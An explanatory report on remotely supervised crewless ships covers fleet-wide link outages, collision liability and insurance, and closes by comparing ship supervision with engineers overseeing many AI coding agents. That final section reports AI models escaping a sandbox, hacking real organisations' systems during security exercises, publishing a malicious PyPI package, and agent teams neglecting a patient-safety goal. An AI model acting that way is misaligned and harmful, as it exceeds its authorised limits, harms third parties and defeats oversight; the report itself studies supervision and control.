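A ship that loses its internet connection cannot reach GPT-5 or the other models in the study, because they run on their providers' servers. If a request fails or takes too long, the system holds position, which people found acceptable in only 45% of the scenes. The system can therefore help while a connected operator is busy or still working out what is happening, but it offers little in a complete outage. Running a model on the ship itself would remove the dependence on a connection. The models tested were from 2025,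 and newer ones may also choose better paths.

### Two dozen boats off California

According to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on internal US Navy documents, a Starlink outage in August 2025 cut off two dozen uncrewed boats that the Navy was testing off the coast of California. The boats were left bobbing in the water, and the test stopped for almost an hour.

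heise's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* gives the date as 18 August and also describes the boats as drifting. Neither account explains whether the boats had stopped because of a programmed fallback or simply because nobody could command them. The difference matters, since a boat that stops by design has followed a plan that somebody could test beforehand. Neither account mentions a collision or damage. The result would be less reassuring in a shipping lane, where two dozen drifting boats would be an obstacle to everyone else.

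The accounts also differ on the extent of the failure. Reuters describes a global outage that affected millions of users, while heise describes one in parts of North America. An owner with ships on several oceans would stay in contact with some of them during a regional outage but could lose contact with all of them during a global one.

The Navy had connection problems before the August outage. During tests with uncrewed boats and flying drones in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. A Navy safety report also attributed the problems to radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the outage, intermittent connection losses disrupted another series of tests, and their causes were not immediately clear.

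The April problem is especially relevant to a centre that wants to add ships, because the ships may have to share data capacity as well as the operator's attention. Suppose six ships share a link of 40 megabits per second, and each needs 1 megabit per second for monitoring or 15 for remote steering. Monitoring all six takes 6 megabits per second. Steering two and monitoring the other four takes 34, but steering three and monitoring three takes 48, which is more than the link can carry. The centre could run smoothly for months and discover this limit only when three ships need help at once. It should therefore test its connection while steering as many ships at once as its emergency plans assume.

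Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of such a cheap and widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. That judgement is reasonable for small uncrewed boats, particularly in a test, but it is harder to apply to a loaded tanker, because people on other ships and along the coast would bear much of the risk.

### When a whole fleet loses its supervisor

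A broken antenna cuts off one ship, but a failure of the network or the control centre can cut off every ship under supervision. Under the security rule, a centre that finds an intruder isolates itself, so if it supervises 30 ships, all 30 have to enter a fallback state or find another controller. An attacker who wanted only to stop the fleet might just need to trigger the alarm.

Having one operator per ship would not prevent this, because 24 operators using the same satellite network would all have lost contact with their boats too. The outage itself is therefore not a fair argument against one-to-many supervision, though the number of ships per operator matters a great deal once the link returns.

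When contact returns, somebody has to check every ship. With MUNIN's ten-minute visits, an operator with six ships would start on the last one 50 minutes after reconnecting. After a one-hour outage, that ship would have gone an hour and 50 minutes without a proper check, while an operator with one ship could begin at once. Several ships may also need help as soon as they reconnect, and the earlier arithmetic, which assumes calls are independent, would greatly underestimate how many. A centre could shorten the queue by calling in off-duty staff during the outage, while they still have time to read up on the ships.

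Supporters of high ratios of ships to supervisors can draw the opposite conclusion. If every ship must be able to operate safely for an hour without contact, it should need little attention in normal operation, so one person can supervise more of them. This is partly right, especially for ships that can safely continue their voyage during an outage. But a ship that can only stop safely may still need frequent help to sail through traffic and reach port.

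The ships can also get in each other's way. For example, five ships with the same software might all head for a waiting area that has room for two. The model form in IMO's Code lists fallback states for one ship at a time, and the Code's provision on events that disable several systems at once also concerns a single ship's systems. An owner could meet these provisions for every ship and still have no workable plan for the fleet. The owner can address this by assigning separate waiting areas in advance and staggering the times when ships enter narrow waters.

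A second control centre, such as the trailer in Japan, protects against a fire or power cut at the first. It does not help if both centres depend on the network that failed, and its staff need time to get to know the ships before they take over. Dividing 24 ships between two networks would limit a single network failure to 12 of them, but the ships' total time without a link would stay about the same because there would be two networks that could fail. Giving every ship access to both networks would also reduce that total, but it would cost more.

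Owners can rehearse a fleet-wide outage. On a quiet day, with crews temporarily aboard, a centre could disconnect all its ships at once and record where each one goes. It could then restore the link and measure how long the operators take to check them all. The flag state could use that time when deciding how many ships each operator may supervise.

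## Who is liable when a remotely supervised ship causes damage

Suppose a remote operator is watching three crewless cargo ships, A, B and C, at night. At 03:00 B's link to shore slows down. The operator's data on B is now up to a minute old, but enough still gets through to keep B from entering a fallback state. At 03:01 an alarm sounds on A, and the operator spends two minutes working out what is wrong and five dealing with it. Meanwhile B is heading for a fishing boat on which nobody is keeping a lookout. B has to start turning by 03:06 to miss the boat, but its navigation software misclassifies the boat as a patch of waves, and B hits it at 03:09. The collision sinks the boat, badly injures one of its crew, and causes both vessels to leak fuel.

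The operator works for a company that runs the control centre for B's owner from another State. The master in charge of all three ships also works at the centre and was asleep at the time of the collision. A supplier in a third State wrote the navigation software, and the collision happened 20 nautical miles off the coast of a fourth.

The MASS Code is a safety code, so it does not determine who has to pay. According to *Act now, not later*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, flag states, coastal states and ultimately the courts decide that. They have to apply rules that governments wrote for ships with crews.

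### Which claims require proof of fault

A 1910 convention governs most collisions between ships. If only one ship was at fault, it is liable for all the damage. If both were at fault, each is liable in proportion to its fault, or for half if a court cannot work out the proportions. If nobody was at fault or the cause is unknown, each side bears its own losses.

Suppose a court puts 80% of the fault on B and 20% on the fishing boat for its missing lookout. If the boat and its catch were worth 600,000 dollars and B needs repairs for 50,000, B's owner pays the boat's owner

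$$0.8 \times 600{,}000 - 0.2 \times 50{,}000 = 470{,}000 \text{ dollars.}$$

For other kinds of damage, governments have agreed on strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In a paper for IMO's Legal Committee, the Comité Maritime International (2024), an association of maritime lawyers, lists pollution, wreck removal, and death or injury of passengers, and assumes that these rules apply to autonomous ships as they do to other ships. If the coastal State has joined the relevant conventions, the losses in the accident fall under different rules.

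| Loss | Who is liable to the victim | Must the victim prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The boat and its catch | B's owner, for B's share of the fault | yes |
| The fisherman's injuries | B's owner, for the full amount | yes |
| Pollution from B's fuel | B's owner | no |
| Pollution from the boat's fuel | the boat's owner | no |
| Removal of the wreck | the boat's owner | no |

The boat's owner may therefore have to pay for a clean-up and a salvage crane and then prove fault to recover the money from B's side, so strict liability helps the coastal State more than it helps the people on the boat.

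Strict liability has a few exceptions, including one for damage that a government caused by neglecting the lights or other navigational aids it has to maintain. Damage caused by a slow commercial satellite link probably would not qualify.

Liability also depends on the ship's fuel. According to LISCR (2026), which runs Liberia's ship registry, the Legal Committee confirmed that no international liability regime covers spills of methanol, ammonia or hydrogen used as ship fuel. A convention on dangerous cargoes will cover them as cargo, probably from November 2027.

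### The shipowner

B's owner is the obvious party to sue. An owner is usually vicariously liable for the negligence of people who work for the ship, and the Comité Maritime International expects this to include a remote operator, whatever their location or title. Letting owners avoid liability by hiring another company to steer would be a major change in maritime law. The boat's owner can also have a court arrest B at its next port until somebody provides security for the claim, which is much easier than pursuing a remote operating company in another country.

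The claimant has to prove that somebody on B's side was negligent and that this contributed to the collision, but may not have to identify the person. The 1910 convention refers to the "fault of the vessel", and Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025) says that this could include "anonymous" fault, where it is clear that someone was careless but not who. Some legal systems go further and treat a hidden defect in a ship as the ship's fault.

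The owner's best defence is probably that the communications link failed. If a satellite service fails without warning, the owner may have had no way to foresee it, and perhaps no choice of provider. Some of the lawyers in the sub-group expected link failures to account for a large share of collisions involving autonomous ships.

In this accident the defence is fairly weak. Fault requires that someone could and should have acted differently, and B's owner had several alternatives. B could have entered its fallback state when the link slowed, avoided the fishing ground at night, or sailed with a second operator on duty. IMO's Code calls for measures to deal with a poor connection, and the sub-group suggested that courts might use the Code to decide what a "reasonable MASS" would do. The Code could then influence who pays, even though it is voluntary and contains no rules on liability.

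### The operator and the master

To hold the operator personally liable, a claimant would have to show that a competent person in the same position would have acted differently. That depends largely on what set off A's alarm. If it was a slowly warming bearing, the operator should have looked at B first. If A was about to hit something, it is hard to call the decision negligent. The operator can also cite the outdated picture of B, since the Comité Maritime International considers that a slow link or incomplete information can reduce or remove a remote operator's negligence.

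The case against the master is different because the master took no action that night. The master is responsible for the ship under the Code, but that alone doesn't put the master at fault in a collision. A claimant would have to find an earlier mistake, such as standing orders that didn't tell operators to wake the master when two ships had problems, or approval of a voyage through the fishing ground without extra staff. The master can answer that nobody called and that leaving the watch to a qualified officer is normal practice at sea.

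Neither the operator nor the master is likely to have enough money to pay for a sunken boat, so the claimant would mainly use their mistakes to establish the owner's liability. The greater dangers for them are losing their licences and being criminally prosecuted.

### The owner's right to limit liability

Even a shipowner who is clearly at fault may not have to pay in full. Under the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC), the maximum depends on the ship's size. For a ship of between 2,000 and 30,000 gross tons, the limit for property claims in force since 2015 is

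$$1{,}510{,}000 + 604\,(T - 2{,}000),$$

where $T$ is the gross tonnage. The result is in special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund that is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. If B has a gross tonnage of 5,000, the limit is about 3.3 million. A separate limit for deaths and injuries is twice as high.

Damage to a small fishing boat would probably not reach the limit, but damage to an undersea power cable could. If B's anchor had damaged a cable and the repair cost 20 million, the cable's owner would receive 3.3 million from B's owner and would look for someone else to sue for the other 16.7 million.

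Owners lose the right to limit their liability only if the claimant proves that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, and that the owner either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. PortNews' *IMO Legal Committee agrees unified interpretation on limitation of liability* (2021) reports that the IMO's Legal Committee agreed on a unified interpretation of this test in July 2021. Under that interpretation, the limit is virtually unbreakable, and mistakes by the master or crew do not count towards breaking it.

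### The centre company

The centre company employs the operator, so it may be liable for the operator's negligence in the same way as the shipowner. A claimant could also accuse the company itself of negligence, for example in its training, its equipment, or its decision to give one person three ships. The company would probably reply that every Administration involved had approved its staffing plan. This approval is useful evidence of care, but weaker if the Administrations relied on the company's own workload estimate.

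In the cable example, whether the centre company can also limit its liability matters a great deal. The LLMC gives this right to a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator, and to anyone for whose "act, neglect or default" the owner is responsible. The centre company could try to qualify in two ways.

The centre could argue that it is the ship's manager or operator. This is plausible if it also handles maintenance, crewing and certificates, but less so if it only steers. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which an unmanned barge, the *Stema Barge II*, had damaged an undersea cable. A company whose staff had gone aboard to run the barge's machinery claimed the right to limit its liability as the barge's operator. The court rejected the claim because an operator in this sense has to manage or control the ship at a higher level than working its equipment. A centre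 that makes the decisions about B's navigation has more control than that company did, but it still might not qualify.

The company's other argument is that B's owner is responsible for the company's mistakes. This argument is stronger, at least for errors in navigation, because it relies on the same rule that lets victims sue the owner for what the operator did. It is less certain for claims about the company's own decisions, such as buying an unreliable server or putting too few people on the night shift. In either case, the parties with a right to limit their liability share a single fund, so the cable's owner could not collect 3.3 million from each of them.

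Being the ship's "operator" also has a disadvantage. The convention on pollution from ships' fuel counts managers and operators as shipowners, so a centre company that persuaded a court it was B's operator could be strictly liable for the spill.

### The software supplier

The fisherman could also sue the company whose software failed to recognise the boat. A negligence claim would be difficult, because he would have to find the mistake in the development process and show that it caused the collision. Hundreds of developers may have worked on the software years earlier, and in some countries the time limit for a claim may have expired.

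Product liability is easier to establish. In many countries, a victim only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Software that cannot tell a fishing boat from waves in good visibility would probably be defective by that standard, but software that fails to do so only in a storm might not be.

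The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Lawyers had disagreed about whether software on its own was a product under the previous directive, from 1985, which still governs older products. The new directive makes several changes that could matter in the accident:

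- A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A supplier that still controls its software after delivery can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a necessary safety update.
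- If the supplier is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue the importer instead.

The directive would cover the fisherman's injuries but not the damage to the boat, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a commercial fishing boat and its nets. The supplier may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. The defence could be important for software that learns from data, because its mistakes are hard to predict.

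Suppliers have no right to limit their liability under the LLMC. In the cable example, where the directive would not apply, the cable's owner would have a strong incentive to sue the supplier for negligence. The 1910 convention does not prevent such claims, but the Comité Maritime International's sub-group noted that they seem to be rare after ordinary collisions, possibly because they are hard to win.

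### The Administration

The Administration that approved three ships per operator is the least likely to pay. A claimant would have to show that the Administration owed a duty to people on other vessels and approved the plan carelessly. Foreign courts generally cannot judge a State's acts of government, and many States also restrict such claims in their own courts.

A classification society that issued the certificates for the Administration has less protection. In a 2020 ruling about a ferry that sank in the Red Sea, the European Court of Justice held that immunity does not necessarily prevent victims from suing a classification society that certified a ship for a foreign State. Classification societies also have no right to limit their liability under the LLMC.

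### What the Code contributes as evidence

IMO's Code can still help a court work out what happened. The company that manages the ship should "clearly identify and document" how it divides tasks between itself, the centre and the ship. If B's owner and the centre company each say the other was supposed to watch the link, this document should show who had the task, or that they never decided. A separate centre company may have its own safety management system, but it has to supplement the ship's, and the centre's certificate has to make clear how the two systems are related. Software should also be traceable to the companies that develop, supply or operate it.

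The logs matter even more, because nobody was aboard B to testify about what they saw from the bridge. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) predicts that recorded data will become more important evidence than crew interviews. Under the Code, the logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote commands and automated decisions. In this case they should show when the link slowed down, what was on the operator's screen, and how the software classified the boat.

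The Code gives IMO's member governments and accident investigators access to the logs on request, but it doesn't mention victims. The fisherman's lawyer would have to obtain the logs through a court, and would need to act quickly because a centre may delete its data after 30 days. The Comité Maritime International's sub-group suggested rules for disclosing documents after collisions that involve AI, and agreed that investigators need AI systems whose decisions they can explain.

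### Who pays in the end

Contracts determine how the companies split the cost of compensation after the victims have been paid. BIMCO, a shipping association, publishes a standard contract called AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 for companies that manage remotely controlled or autonomous ships. Haynes Boone's *AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 and Certification for Autonomous Vessels in the U.K* (2025) explains that AUTOSHIPMAN keeps the liability framework of SHIPMAN, BIMCO's contract for conventional ships. The new contract expands the definition of "Crew" to include the operators in the control centre.

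That small change could cost B's owner a lot of money. One SHIPMAN-type management contract, available through CapEdge, protects the manager from liability for the crew's mistakes, even grossly negligent ones, unless they result from the manager's own failure in crew management. It also caps the manager's liability at ten times the annual fee. If AUTOSHIPMAN works the same way and the centre company also manages the crew, the company would owe B's owner nothing for the operator's mistake alone. The owner would have to prove that the company managed its operators badly, for instance by giving them too many ships. With an annual fee of 150,000 dollars, the owner could then recover at most 1.5 million.

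AUTOSHIPMAN requires the manager to use its "best endeavours" and follow "sound ROC management practice". The contract does not define that practice, and Haynes Boone expects its meaning to develop with experience, so experts could disagree in court about whether three ships per operator was sound. An owner can avoid the argument by adding a maximum number of ships per operator to the contract. The maximum could vary with the waters, since the contract already has a box for the ship's operating area, based on where the centre can support it.

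Insurance is clearer. Most large ships have liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are insurers owned by their members. The main clubs share very large claims through a pool. Hill Dickinson's *International Group confirms pooling arrangements for autonomous vessels* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the clubs have confirmed that the pool is open to claims from ships at every level of autonomy, including those with nobody aboard. The usual underwriting conditions apply. B's club would treat the collision as a normal claim even if a mistake at the control centre caused it, and usually even if a cyberattack did, subject to the club's rules.

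The clubs do not cover the control centre's own liabilities. The company needs ordinary business insurance for events such as an operator's injury at work or a fire that destroys the servers. It should also check whether that insurance covers a claim from the fisherman, because an office policy may exclude collisions at sea. A centre company with little insurance and a contractual cap on its liability has less to lose from an accident than the shipowner, which weakens its financial reason to hire another operator.

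### If everyone was careful

Suppose instead that B had a good backup link, both links failed without warning, and the software made an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. If the fishing boat had also kept a proper lookout, nobody would be at fault, and the boat's owner would bear the loss. This can also happen with conventional ships, but the Comité Maritime International expects it to become more common with autonomous ones. Its paper sets out several remedies without recommending any of them.

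Strict liability for autonomous ships would be the clearest solution for victims, and it would put the cost on the owner who benefits from the technology. But it could be unfair to an owner whose ship kept its course exactly as the collision regulations require and was hit by a crewed ship that suddenly turned in front of it. A defence of contributory negligence would deal with the simplest cases. Strict liability would also give owners a reason to conceal that the software had been steering, and a ship that switched between modes would come under different liability rules several times in one voyage.

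A milder option is to presume that the autonomous ship was at fault unless its owner proves otherwise. The 1910 convention rules out such legal presumptions, but a judge may still infer fault from the facts of a particular case, for instance if a ship did something very strange. Oddly, a court in the EU may presume that B's software was defective when the fisherman sues the supplier, even though no law may presume that B was at fault in the collision.

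Courts could also treat a defective ship as a ship at fault. A ship would be defective if it was less safe than the maritime world is entitled to expect, and its owner would have to keep it updated to that standard on every voyage. This seems the most practical choice for now, because it fits the wording of the 1910 convention and the victim would not have to find a careless person. However, national courts might apply it differently, and an owner could in effect face strict liability. The sub-group was wary of setting a higher standard for autonomous ships than for others.

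New international liability rules are unlikely soon. When the lawyers presented their research to the Legal Committee in 2024, delegations broadly agreed to consider liability in depth, preferably once the Code was available, according to Comité Maritime International's *CMI on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships at LEG111*. In April 2026 the committee adopted a revised road map for autonomous ships but rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session. LISCR reports that the committee considered the group premature before the safety committee had finished the Code. The safety committee adopted the Code a month later, which removed that objection, but IMO has been reluctant before, turning down a general regime for ships' liability to third parties in 1997.

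The sub-group pointed out that a collision involving an ordinary ship would raise many of the same questions if its flag state let it sail on autopilot with an empty bridge whenever no other vessel was within five nautical miles.

### Blaming the master or the company

The Code requires every ship to have one responsible human master, partly to prevent five companies from all blaming each other. Supporters can argue that a named person has a reason to check the voyage plan, ask for more staff and refuse to sail when something is wrong. The master's overriding authority also gives that person the power to act. Some of the sub-group's lawyers suggested that if a human master is overseeing the ship, courts can apply much the same standard of care as on a conventional bridge.

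The objection is that the master may be responsible for a situation the employer created. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. B's master did not write the software, choose the satellite service or draw up the rota. If investigators stop once they have found a person to blame, the company can replace the master and keep assigning three ships to each operator.

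LISCR reports that delegations at the April 2026 session were concerned that seafarers suspected of crimes still face arbitrary detention and long legal proceedings, despite 2024 guidelines on fair treatment. Those guidelines cover seafarers, so they may not protect a remote master. The P&I clubs do not regard control centre staff as seafarers for insurance purposes, and other institutions could reach the same conclusion.

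The fairness of blaming the master depends largely on whether the master could have changed the number of ships. A master who could have moved B to another desk, or called in a second operator at the company's expense, and decided not to bears real responsibility. If managers had fixed the rota and ignored the master's complaints, blaming the master would do nothing to prevent the next accident. Overriding authority over a ship is of little use to a master who can't change the staffing, and a master who expects to lose the job for refusing a third ship may accept it.

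The staffing decision can then count as the company's own fault, but a claimant would still have to prove that it caused the accident. An operator watching only B could have understood the situation by 03:03, two minutes after A's alarm and three minutes before B had to turn. If commands were still reaching B within three minutes, a second operator would probably have prevented the collision. If the link had failed completely by 03:03, extra staff would have made no difference, and the claimant would have to rely on the missing fallback instead.

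The claimant would also need evidence that the company should have known about the risk. The centre's logs might show that two ships had needed the same operator at the same time on twenty earlier nights. The company might have added ship C without repeating its risk assessment, or ignored reports of near misses. A company that had tested its operators with simultaneous calls and kept a colleague on standby would be much harder to fault, even if it assigned three ships to each person.

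Proving the company's own fault would probably affect how the companies divide the costs more than how much the victims receive. It could let B's owner recover money from the centre company despite the contract's protection for crew mistakes. It would rarely break the limit on liability, because the claimant would have to show that senior managers knew an accident would probably result. Showing that they saved money on a second operator would not be enough. The company would be more likely to lose the limit if its managers had read repeated warnings that a collision was likely and still changed nothing.

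A master and a manager can each be answerable for their own decisions. The document that divides tasks between the owner and the centre could name the master of each ship and the manager who sets the number of ships per operator. The centre could also log every request from a master or operator for fewer ships, and the answer. After an accident, investigators could then see whether the master had made such a request and who had refused it.

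## How far the ship model fits the supervision of AI agents

A hypothetical software engineer supervises twenty coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change computer programs. One is fixing a bug, another is moving customer records to a new database, and each can read files, run commands and download software. The engineer assigns tasks, answers the agents' questions, approves risky steps and checks the results. The job is much the same as that of a remote operator with twenty ships, except that no authority has approved the arrangement and no colleague is on watch.

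AI companies already look to other industries for methods. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, compares AI safety documents with those of aviation and nuclear power. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) also borrowed from another industry, using a review of human factors in remote ship operation for an experiment with automated cars. The point-by-point comparison of ships with AI agents below is original analysis. It can suggest which ship practices are worth trying, but it cannot prove that they work for agents.

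### Driverless taxis and their remote advisers

Driverless taxis fall between ships and AI agents, because each remote worker serves far more vehicles than any operator in the ship trials. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-car company, reports that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

Parked cars count towards the fleet, so the number of moving cars per assistant is lower. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week. If a moving car averages 20 miles an hour, which is only a guess, the number moving at any moment is about

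$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{168 \times 20} \approx 1{,}190,$$

or 17 per assistant.

Such a high ratio is possible because the assistants do not have to watch the cars constantly. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, quoted by TechYes (2026), Waymo said that its assistants do not steer and give advice only when a car's software requests it. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that a car can reject the advice. Staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but Waymo told the senator that they had never done so on American roads.

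Under this arrangement, the software determines when a human gets involved. If it mistakes a flooded road for a wet one and doesn't request help, the assistants won't know to correct it. MUNIN's designers planned regular visits to each ship to catch such errors, and accepted that each operator would supervise far fewer ships as a result.

Cars can also wait more safely than ships. A taxi can usually stop within seconds and stay where it is, whereas a ship needs minutes to stop and then drifts. In Colley and colleagues' simulation, each car already had a path for the first 200 metres of a 600-metre stretch of road works. If the operator took too long to provide the rest of the path, the car held up the traffic behind it. Stopping usually does less harm than a collision would, but it is dangerous on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine.

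The 23 participants in that experiment guided between one and four cars at a time. All the requests arrived together, and the participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. They could handle several requests at once, but did so less well. The software allowed up to seven simultaneous requests, but Colley and colleagues stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four were highly demanding. An assistant with 17 moving cars therefore depends on only a few of them needing help at the same time. A power cut to a city's traffic lights could produce hundreds of requests within minutes.

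The form of the request also mattered. Participants liked choosing between paths that the software proposed, and resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw a path with the mouse. At the standard zoom level, guiding a car took at least three inputs when participants chose a proposed path and ten when they drew one. Designers of coding agents can similarly save users time by having an agent present two complete solutions instead of asking about every step, but the user may then overlook a better solution that the agent did not offer.

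Outsiders have trouble comparing the companies' staffing. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven of them and found that their safety practices varied and that they disclosed little. It also argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup driver. By the same reasoning, an agent that can publish software on its own needs closer supervision than one whose work a colleague checks before release.

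### Twenty agents at one desk

The fan-out formula shows how independent the engineer's agents would have to be. To serve twenty agents, the engineer must be able to leave each one alone for 19 times as long as it takes to check it:

$$\frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = 20 \quad \Rightarrow \quad NT = 19\,IT.$$

If a check takes five minutes, each agent has to work unattended for 95 minutes. Agents can run for that long. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined runs of about 10 to 34 hours in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). But an agent's neglect time may be much shorter than its run, because an agent that runs for ten hours may have gone wrong in the first hour.

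Requests for approval can use up the engineer's time even sooner. Suppose each agent asks for permission six times an hour and the engineer needs a minute to read each request properly. Twenty agents then produce two hours of reading every hour. Unless software takes over part of the decision, the engineer has to leave agents idle or approve some requests unread. A shipowner could use the same calculation to rule out a control room with that workload before the first voyage.

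A supervisor who reads every request carefully may still miss the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that staff found while using a model trained for long tasks. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI concluded that when a run lasts hours, days or weeks, checking single actions no longer shows where the run is heading. The company paused access to the model, then added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

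The eighteen brief oil alarms on *Viking Sky* presented a similar problem, because each looked harmless alone. An engineer supervising twenty agents needs to see each agent's latest request and what it has done over the whole run, such as the systems it has contacted and the permissions it has gained.

People cannot read everything that the agents produce. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person spending one minute on each of these would have needed about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work. A person in charge of many agents therefore mostly supervises the software that watches them.

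Colley and colleagues' results do not show how many coding agents an engineer can follow, because guiding a car past road works is a short task with a visible result. A direct test would give the same engineers three, ten and twenty agents, plant faults in some of the work, and measure how many faults the engineers catch and how long they take. It should also record how often they approve a request without opening it. The simulator experiments with ships suggest measuring this separately from how well the engineers think they are coping.

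### An operational envelope for an agent

For a coding agent, an operational envelope could list which files the agent may change, which systems it may contact, how much money it may spend, how long it may run and which steps need a person's approval. The engineer could write most of this in an hour, but the agent's software has to enforce it because an instruction alone may fail.

Anthropic's four incidents illustrate both points. They occurred during security exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The model was also not told which systems belonged to the exercise. In all four cases, it broke into real organisations' systems.

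One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company. It still treated the company as part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic later reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. An explicit boundary would probably have helped in this case.

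Claude Mythos 5 responded less well to such changes. It had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. When Anthropic reran the exercise with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A company therefore needs a technical barrier to back up the written limits, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

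Software can often detect when a ship reaches its operating limits, because water depth, wind and position are measurable. This is harder for an AI agent, whose limits may depend on facts that no sensor measures, such as whether a customer has agreed to a test or whether anyone still uses an old file. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether an agent's action was within its limits.

Shipping also has flag states to approve a ship's operating envelope. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most capable systems. The institute wants to help develop standards but does not aim to impose requirements. Where no outside body sets a limit, a company decides for itself whether one engineer can supervise twenty agents, even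 though it saves money by allowing it.

This lack of an agreed envelope weakens the comparison. Companies have no standard to adopt, and limits that work for one program may be useless for another. A company can still follow the ship practice internally by writing an envelope for each type of task and refusing to start an agent without one.

### Reviewing the arrangement when an agent joins

Adding a ship takes months, while adding an agent may take one click. A full review for each new agent would make little sense if some run for only two minutes. The company could instead require a review when the engineer's total number of agents passes a set limit, when agents receive new permissions or a new model, or when agents that used to work separately start to depend on each other.

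The last of these changes can have surprising effects. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one managing the project and eight writing code. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000.

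The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. With treatment at 4,000 dollars and discharge at 500, the average cost was at least

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445 \text{ dollars.}$$

The agents therefore had to choose which goal to put first. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

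A company could not have predicted these results by testing one agent, or by testing a team on the other task. This makes the ship lesson stricter, because reviewers have to test the agents together on the kind of work they will do. The lesson applies less to twenty agents with unrelated tasks, which are more like ships on separate routes.

OpenAI proposes something similar for a different stage, training. Its September document calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company that uses agents could likewise make its approval expire unless someone renews it with current test results.

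### A named person with the authority to act

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coding agents kept to their own parts of the program. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the fault once they found it.

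The researchers then tried several ways to organise the team. The table gives the estimated gains across the five models. The last column shows how much of each gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Part of the gain explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
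|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points higher | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points higher, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points higher | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points higher | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points higher | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. It was responsible for making sure the complete program met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document led to little extra testing, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' individual decisions more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, while the lead alone had uneven results with two of the models.

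Other ways to assign responsibility did not close the gap. In one version, every coding agent was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. In another, the agents had to report any concern to the project manager, who would decide what to do. That manager resembles a ship's master who is asleep until someone calls, and if no agent runs the complete program, nobody discovers a problem to report.

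The experiment supports the ship rule of one responsible person, provided that person has a duty to check the work and the power to change things. A company that only names an engineer as responsible for twenty agents has copied only the part of the rule that helps assign blame. The engineer should also be responsible for the final test of the combined work and be able to reduce the number of agents.

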